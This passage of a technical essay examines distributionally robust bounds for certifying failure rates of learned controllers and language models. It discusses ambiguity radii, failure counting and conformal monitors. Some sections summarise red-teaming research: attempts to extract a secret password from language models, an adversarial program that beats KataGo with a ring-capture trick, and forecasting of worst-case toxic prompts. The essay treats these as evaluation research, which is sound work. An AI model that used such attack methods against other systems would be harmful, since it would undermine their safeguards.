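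One way to set the radius of the ambiguity set is to tie it to evidence the engineers hold. In the linear models with normal shocks that Hansen and Sargent often use, the worst case is still normal but has a different mean and spread, which affects every observation.

The gust controller's worst-case failure rate depends heavily on which disturbance models the set includes. Suppose the engineers have 100 real flights. If they consider only steady headwinds, a detection error of 10% allows a headwind of up to 0.026 per gust, under which the controller fails 3.4 times per million. If they consider every distribution of the gust sequence, the worst case is the two-level distribution, and the best test for it checks whether any of the flights had a failing sequence. The detection error is then about ½(1 − q)¹⁰⁰, which equals 10% at q ≈ 0.016, so the same evidence allows a failure rate of 16,000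 per million.

The corresponding KL radii are 0.033 and 0.14, so no single radius represents a detection error of 10%. For n flights, the second calculation gives q* ≈ 1.6/n for any controller with p far below 1.6/n, so the rule now amounts to counting failures.

### Reporting the critical radius

Engineers often find it easier to say what failure rate they can accept than how wrong their simulator might be. They can fix the acceptable rate first and report the *critical radius*, the smallest radius at which q* reaches that rate.

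Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, develop this idea for average costs. For a random cost R and a threshold y, they define the stability of a system as

$$I_y(P)=\inf_Q\{D(Q\|P):\mathbb{E}_Q[R]\ge y\},$$

the smallest KL divergence that raises the average cost to y. They compare it with the argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which gained credibility because a hidden factor would have had to be implausibly strong to explain the data away. A system is convincing in the same sense if only an implausible change in its environment would break it.

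If R is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, the smallest harmful change is the two-level distribution again, and the stability is the coin divergence d_f(q, p) at the tolerated rate q. For the gust controller and a tolerated rate of one in 100,000,

$$10^{-5}\ln 10+(1-10^{-5})\ln\frac{1-10^{-5}}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 0.000014.$$

| Distance | Critical radius for 1 failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| KL | 0.000014 |
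| Chi-square | 0.000081 |
| Total variation | 0.000009 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 0.000003 |
| 2-Wasserstein | 0.001 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 |

Rounding every gust to three decimal places moves a sequence by about 0.003, three times the critical 2-Wasserstein radius. A steady headwind would have to reach 0.049 per gust before the controller failed once in 100,000 flights, and its KL divergence would be 0.12, about 8,500 times the critical KL radius of 0.000014. Engineers can judge whether a headwind of 0.049 is realistic, but they have little basis for judging a KL divergence of 0.000014.

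The choice of distance also limits what the critical radius can measure. For an f-divergence, the radius reflects only p, as q* does. The one-in-a-billion controller has a critical KL radius of 0.000082, about six times that of the one-in-a-million controller. A Wasserstein radius can reflect more than p. For the controller with the decimal-place bug, the critical 2-Wasserstein radius is at most 0.000003, more than 300 times smaller than for the original controller.

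When R measures the severity of an outcome rather than whether it is a failure, the stability can be hard to estimate. Namkoong and colleagues prove a limit on how fast any estimator's error can shrink, and the limit gets worse as the threshold moves into the tail. For severities with a tail like the exponential distribution's, the error shrinks like n^(−1/2) as long as the threshold is at most twice the average severity. At ten times the average, it shrinks like n^(−1/10), apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

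### Why certification comes back to counting failures

For the gust controller, certifying a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 with a KL ball requires showing that the distribution of real gusts is within a KL divergence of 0.000014 of the simulator's. Data from real flights would have to rule out models just beyond that radius, including the two-level distribution with a failure rate slightly above one in 100,000.

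By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the most powerful test between two models uses only their likelihood ratio. Suppose that k of n recorded flights contain a failing sequence. The log likelihood ratio of the two-level model against the simulator is

$$k\ln\frac{q}{p}+(n-k)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The two models differ only in how often failing gust sequences occur, so all 100 gust readings from a flight give no more information about which model is right than knowing whether the sequence was a failing one. No analysis of the full record can therefore reject the two-level model faster than counting failures does.

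By the binomial limit, counting failures takes about 300,000 flights without a failure. If the simulator is exactly right, there is a 26% chance that at least one of those flights fails, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 474,000. The flights need not use the controller under test. The tester can record gust sequences and replay them in the simulator, provided that the controller does not influence the gusts and the rest of the simulator is accurate enough.

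300,000 failure-free sequences are enough to establish the one-in-100,000 limit without a simulator or a ball. The same holds for a chi-square or total variation ball around the whole sequence, because its critical radius must also exclude this two-level model. A certificate based on fewer flights must therefore rely on something other than the flight data.

### Buying certainty with structure

A useful bound usually also requires an assumption that relates rare disturbance sequences to common ones. If gusts are independent and identically distributed, a flight with 100 gusts gives 100 observations of a one-dimensional distribution instead of one observation of a 100-dimensional distribution.

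When the components of a disturbance are independent, *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) avoids the slow convergence in high dimensions by putting a separate Wasserstein ball around the empirical distribution of each component. The resulting set contains the true distribution with a stated confidence and shrinks at the faster, low-dimensional rate. With 10,000 recorded flights, the empirical distribution of the gust at any one step is typically about 0.013 from the true one, compared with about 11 for the whole sequence. If all steps share one distribution, the case studied in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025), the engineers can pool a million gusts, and the distance falls to about 0.0013.

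In *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances*, Gracia, Ho and colleagues (2026) apply a related idea to robots with linear dynamics. To their knowledge, earlier sampling-based motion planners treated the size of a Wasserstein set as a tuning parameter, probably because choosing a size with a guarantee required too much data and computation. Learning several low-dimensional sets instead of one large one often reduces the data and computation needed by orders of magnitude.

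A small radius for each gust is still not enough. Within 0.0013 of the simulator's gust distribution, about one gust in 46,000 can be a jump of 60 standard deviations, and the controller then fails in about 1,900 flights per million. Assuming independent gusts does not, on its own, give a tighter bound than counting failures in n test flights. If a single jump always causes failure, the 100n gusts in those flights give more opportunities to observe a jump, but the 100 gusts in each flight also make failure more likely. The jumps that would probably appear in n flights are therefore those that cause failure in more than about 3 out of every n flights.

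A limit on the size of a single gust breaks this tie, because failure then takes many moderate gusts, and those are common enough to measure. For independent gusts with one distribution, and any θ > 0,

$$P(\text{sum}\ge 47.53)\ \le\ e^{-47.53\,\theta}\,\big(\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]\big)^{100},$$

where X is one gust. If no gust exceeds ten standard deviations, e^{θX} is bounded, and a concentration inequality like the one Dietrich and colleagues used gives an upper limit on its average. Setting θ = 0.4753 in advance, engineers need about 3,600 flights to certify one failure in 50,000, provided the recorded gusts match the simulator. (Even perfect knowledge of the average would give 1.24 in 100,000, so this inequality cannot certify one in 100,000.)

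Stronger assumptions cut the number further. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that their radius has fewer degrees of freedom when the model has few unknown parameters. It has only two if the gusts are normal with an unknown mean and spread.

| Assumption about real gusts | Real flights needed to certify 1 failure in 50,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 150,000 |
| Independent, one distribution, none above 10 standard deviations | about 3,600 |
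| Independent and normal, unknown mean and spread | about 16 |

The recorded flights can test some of these assumptions. With 3,600 flights, a correlation of 0.01 between gusts would be obvious, because it nearly doubles the variance of the sums. But suppose that a storm adds 0.5 to every gust on one flight in 10,000. The controller then fails about 60 times per million, three times the certified rate, and there is a 70% chance that none of the recorded flights met such a storm.

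## What does the bound certify about a learned agent?

Once the engineers have tested the gust controller and settled on a radius, they can write the result as a single sentence. Suppose a million simulated episodes produced no failure, which puts p below 3 per million with 95% confidence, and the engineers accept a KL radius of 0.05. Their certificate is then:

> With 95% confidence, this version of the controller fails in at most 0.73% of 100-step episodes. This bound assumes the simulator's equations of motion and definition of failure, and that real gust sequences follow a distribution within a KL divergence of 0.05 of independent standard normal gusts.

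People will quote the 0.73%, but it holds only together with the rest of the sentence.

### The terms of the certificate

"This version" means one set of network weights. Retraining voids the certificate, because it changes which gust sequences make the controller fail, and no formula connects the old p to the new one. The engineers can replay the same million sequences with the new weights only if the training did not use them, since a network trained on the test sequences may handle those and fail on others. To be 95% sure that 20 successive certificates are all correct, the engineers need the same correction as for picking the best of several versions, which raises the certified rate from 0.73% to 0.81%.

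The equations of motion matter because they help determine which gusts are fatal. Suppose the real motors are a little weaker than the simulated ones, so that the controller fails when the gusts sum to 42.78 instead of 47.53. The real gusts still follow the simulator's distribution exactly, so the divergence is zero. Yet the controller now fails 9.4 times per million under the nominal model, and the worst case over the same ball is 0.86%, which is above the certified rate. The ball doesn't account for weaker motors because it contains only alternative gust distributions. Engineers can include motor strength in the calculation by treating it as a disturbance that the simulator draws afresh for every episode.

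The definition of failure can be too narrow. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) told language models to keep a password secret and then tried to extract it. They scored each attempt by the probability that the reply's first token (a word or piece of a word) was the password. They also sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters, which leaked the password in 388 of them. In 170 of those, the password appeared only after the first token, so the score could not capture the leak.

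A rate per episode is an average over all weather. A certified rate of 0.73% is compatible with near-certain failure on any flight that takes off into a storm, as long as such flights are rare enough. It also does not limit how failures cluster. If 1,000 aircraft fly on the same morning, the certificate limits the average number of failures to 7.3, but all 1,000 could fail together on 0.73% of mornings. If failures are independent, a single aircraft that fails at the certified rate has a 52% chance of failing at least once in 100 flights. (For the DRS-gatekeeper safety filter, the guarantee covers a single decision instead of an episode.)

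### Episodes the simulator never produces

The last condition, that the real distribution lies inside the ball, is the hardest to check. In the study of simulated cars that compared measured shifts with the assumed radius, every shift exceeded the radius. Learned agents add another difficulty, because a network's response to inputs unlike its training data is close to arbitrary, and the simulator often lacks such inputs too.

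Suppose the wind sensor freezes on one real flight in 10,000, and the simulator has no frozen sensors. The real distribution then differs from the simulator's on a tiny fraction of flights, but its KL and chi-square divergences are infinite, and the certificate does not apply at any radius. There is a simple repair. If a fraction m of real episodes contains something the simulator cannot produce, and the rest follow a distribution inside the ball, then

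$$Q(A)\ \le\ (1-m)\,q^*+m.$$

Showing with 95% confidence that m is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real flights without such an event. Someone also has to recognise the event when it happens, which is harder than counting crashes.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* assumes that the real system does nothing the simulator rules out, yet one of its motivating examples is a drone swarm in which one drone deliberately ignores the common control strategy. If the simulated drones always follow that strategy, no f-divergence radius around the distribution of their trajectories covers a swarm with such a drone. The method eases this problem by comparing distributions of the monitor's prediction error, a single number, instead of distributions of whole trajectories, because two swarms that never fly the same path can still produce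 similar errors.

### Opponents who look for the failure

In Go, the disturbances are the other player's moves. In work first released in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. They froze its network and trained a second program to beat it. The second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. Its best-known trick was to lure KataGo into building a ring of connected stones and then capture the ring. Skilled human players learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

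Suppose a program loses one game in 1,000 to the opponents its testers sampled. By the coin formula, any opponent who beats it 97% of the time has a KL divergence of at least 6.6 from those opponents, more than 100 times the radius of 0.05. Any ambiguity set that contains such an opponent has a worst-case failure probability of at least 97%, so enlarging the ball does not help. A useful certificate therefore has to exclude the opponent by assumption. Ordinary games are no evidence for that assumption, because such opponents appear only after someone has searched for them.

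The worst case over a ball of disturbance models concentrates the extra probability on one agent's failures. An opponent with access to the agent has a strong incentive to do the same, while weather would do so only by coincidence.

KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, but the weakness persisted. In 2024 Tom Tseng and several of the researchers behind the original attack tried three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of training against fresh attackers, and a different network architecture. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the ring. Testing a defended program against old attackers therefore gave little information about its failure rate against new ones.

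### Other agents who merely react

Most of the people around a robot are not trying to make it fail, but they do respond to it. A pedestrian who would cross in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so retraining the car can change the disturbance distribution as well as the failure event. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, carry a guarantee from one policy to the next by limiting how strongly other agents can react. They assume Lipschitz constants for the car's motion and for the pedestrian's response to it. From these they derive a constant β such that

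$$\max_t\|y_t(\text{new})-y_t(\text{old})\|\ \le\ \beta\cdot\max_t\|u_t(\text{new})-u_t(\text{old})\|,$$

where y is the pedestrian's state and u the car's control input. They then widen the safety margin around the pedestrian's predicted path to allow for this change. They also need a safe starting point, usually a very cautious first policy.

The size of β depends heavily on the constants. Suppose a unit change in the controls shifts the car's state by at most 0.1 at each step, and a unit change in the car's state shifts the pedestrian by at most 0.1. If differences otherwise persist without growing, β is about 50 after 100 steps, and changing the controls by 0.01 adds half a metre to the margin. If differences in the pedestrian's state can also grow by 10% a step, β is about 13,800, and the same change adds 138 metres. There may be no useful constant for an opponent who searches for weaknesses,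 because a slight change in the agent's policy can make a different attack possible.

### Lipschitz constants for neural controllers

Wasserstein balls can include sequences that the simulator never produces, but computing the bound requires the distance from each sequence to failure, or a Lipschitz constant L for the safety margin. Neural networks make both hard to obtain. A change too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer, so a controller that depends on a network may have failing sequences very close to ordinary ones.

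Engineers can get a valid L by multiplying limits for each layer of the network, and then for each time step. The product can be very large. For example, a limit of 1.1 per step becomes about 13,800 over 100 steps. For the gust controller and an ∞-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, the true constant of 10 gave a bound of 1.6 failures per million. If the engineers could prove only L = 100 for the same controller, the bound would be 87 per million, and with L = 400 it would be 23%.

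Estimating L from sampled episodes avoids the huge product, but the steepest slope in a sample cannot exceed the true maximum. The resulting bound can be too low, and for the controller with the decimal-place bug it would be far too low.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, a set with two radii, ε and ρ, that deals with part of this problem. Every outcome may move by up to ε, and a fraction ρ of outcomes may move anywhere. The worst-case failure probability is at most the nominal probability of landing within ε of the failure event, plus ρ. For the gust controller, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.0001 give a bound of about 102 failures per million, nearly all from ρ. The set includes the frozen sensor, and ρ is the fraction of episodes for which the simulator gives no guidance.

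### Guarantees at 80% and 90%

Most applications of these ideas to learned systems use conformal prediction, as the monitors for the simulated cars did. With K past prediction errors and an allowed failure rate δ, the margin is the ⌈(K+1)(1−δ)⌉-th smallest error. The robust version uses a larger error from the same list.

*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* tests a monitor that observes a simulated F-16 for 100 time steps and predicts whether it will stay above 60 feet for the next five. To create a known shift, the researchers added random noise to the height in one flight, with a standard deviation of 3 feet for the 2,000 calibration flights and 3.5 feet for the test flights. The allowed failure rate was 20%, and the total variation radius was 0.142. Under total variation, the radius is subtracted from the allowed failure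 rate, leaving 5.8%, so the robust margin is the 1,885th smallest error instead of the 1,601st. This was the test in which the robust monitor reached its 80% target and the uncorrected version did not. Two other monitors, which bound the error of each condition separately to show an operator what went wrong, reached 80% even without the robust correction because their bounds were already conservative.

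Rahaman and colleagues applied the approach to planning. In ORCA, a simulator of agents that steer around each other, a car drives along a two-lane corridor with one vehicle coming towards it and another moving the same way in the other lane. They created ten shifted environments by changing the other vehicles' speeds and, in steps, their destinations. They then trained a diffusion model on five of these environments to generate synthetic prediction errors. During a drive, the planner measures how much the other vehicles move sideways and uses the model to generate errors typical of that behaviour. The ball then has to cover only the gap between generated and real errors, whereas without the model one large ball would have to cover all ten environments.

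They compared four planners, all with an allowed failure rate of 10%. The one with fixed calibration data often broke its safety constraint when it planned once at the start and never revised. So did the one that used generated data without an ∞-Wasserstein ball, which suggests that the generator alone was not accurate enough. The other two planners, which combined generated data with the ball, kept 90% coverage and near-perfect safety in all ten environments, including the five that the generator had never seen. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions for the first two planners, even where their predictions were poor.

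The experiment favors the method more than deployment would. One of the two robust planners used a radius estimated from test data. The other used a radius from a formula that bounds the 2-Wasserstein distance, which does not by itself bound the ∞-Wasserstein distance, since the latter can be larger. The safety theorem also assumes that the planner finds a feasible plan at every step. Rahaman and colleagues leave for future work the case where other vehicles react to the car's plans.

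These failure rates are far from the gust controller's. A robot that makes ten trips a day could fail once a day and still meet a 10% limit. The table compares what the same methods need at 10% and at one in a million.

| Requirement | Allowed failure rate 10% | Allowed failure rate 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration runs for ordinary conformal prediction | 9 | 999,999 |
| Runs for the version that Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use, at 95% confidence | about 150 | about 1.5 trillion |
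| Total variation radius | below 0.1 | below 0.000001 |
| Nominal failure rate needed over a KL ball of radius 0.05 | 3.1% | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁰⁰ |

The second row is so large because Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues subtract √(ln(1/δ′)/2N) from the allowed failure rate, where N is the number of runs and δ′ the chance of unlucky calibration data. That term must be smaller than the allowed rate, so the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of that rate. A different inequality would reduce the number of runs, though not below the requirement in the first row. Robust conformal methods succeed at an allowed failure rate of 10%, but this is not evidence that the same balls give useful bounds for rare disasters.

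### The worst prompt among billions

For a language model, the disturbances are the prompts people send. A developer may test a million prompts before release and then receive billions, so the test will probably miss the worst ones. In 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast these failures. They score every test prompt by how close the model comes to failing, plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fit a straight line and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

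Schwarzer and Niekum checked the forecast on 85,601 real user prompts that the WildChat dataset marks as toxic. The score was based on the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each setting, they fitted the line to a sample of 44 prompts and repeated this 200 times. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size, the highest actual probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. This factor did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, it was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

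These errors came from extrapolating the tail beyond the data, not from distribution shift. The test and deployment prompts came from the same pool, so the distance between the two distributions was zero, and a distributionally robust method with a radius equal to that distance would have added no margin. The evidence covers only one score and one collection of prompts, and it concerns how bad the worst prompt is, not how often the model fails.

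They also proved that small distances give little protection when there is a shift. Suppose the test scores follow an exponential distribution, and deployment is the same except that two prompts in every N come from a copy of that distribution, moved upwards so that it starts D above the score that one test prompt in N exceeds. The divergence and the distance then satisfy

$$D(Q\|P)\le\frac{3}{N}\ln(1+2e^{D}),\qquad W(Q,P)\le\frac{2(\ln N+D)}{N}.$$

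For a billion prompts and D = 10, the KL divergence is at most 0.00000003 and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.00000006. The score that one prompt in a billion exceeds is 20.7 in testing but at least 30.7 in deployment, a level that only one test prompt in 22 trillion would reach. As N grows, both distances approach zero, but the gap between the two scores stays at D or more.

This agrees with the coin formula. An event with a nominal probability of one in 22 trillion can have a probability of about 3 in a billion within a KL ball of that tiny radius. A cap on the tail works better here, as it does for the gust controller. If no high score is more than ρ times as common in deployment as in testing, the developer can allow for the shift by making the forecast for ρ times as many prompts. The adjusted forecast still has any error it would have without the shift.

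Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until the line fits, rather than changing the forecast. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords not used in training. Their first attempt on the toxic prompts failed. To keep the model close to the original, they penalised the KL divergence at the first token it generated. The divergence stayed below 0.7 there, but was between 6.8 and 14.8 at the first token of the actual reply. The models they checked had collapsed and answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. Their measured risk was extremely low because such models almost never open with an offensive word. With the penalty in the right place and a gentler form of training, models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally, and the forecast improved on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts.

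### Is a stated radius better than none?

Defenders of these bounds can argue that an ordinary simulation result also has a radius, of zero. A claim of "one failure in a million" assumes that the simulator's gust distribution is exactly right, and people who make such claims rarely state this assumption. Others can test a stated radius. For example, if real gusts had a correlation of 0.01, their KL divergence from the simulator would be 0.15, which would violate the certificate's condition. A test on a log of 100 flights would detect this more than 99% of the time.

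Critics answer that the number rests on a hidden judgement. Rahaman and colleagues state that nobody can know the size of the shift without prior knowledge, and that one could treat the radius as a "tuning knob", as engineers do in robust control. Tuning the radius is reasonable when designing a cautious controller, but in a certificate it lets engineers choose the assumption that gives the result they want. Engineers who need a failure rate of at most 0.1% for the gust controller can certify it by changing the radius from 0.05 to 0.0048, and few readers would know which radius is more realistic.

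Both sides are right, but about different errors. Flight data can easily reveal an error that alters every flight, such as correlated gusts, and a stated radius makes that check possible. But the worst case in a KL ball comes from errors that leave nearly every flight unchanged, and for those the critics' complaint stands. The complaint is weaker when the engineers justify the radius. For example, the likelihood-ratio cap of 20 came from assuming that the model could be wrong only about how often each of 20 weather regimes occurs, and a meteorologist can dispute that assumption. She has no basis for disputing a KL limit of 0.05 until the engineers explain where it came from.
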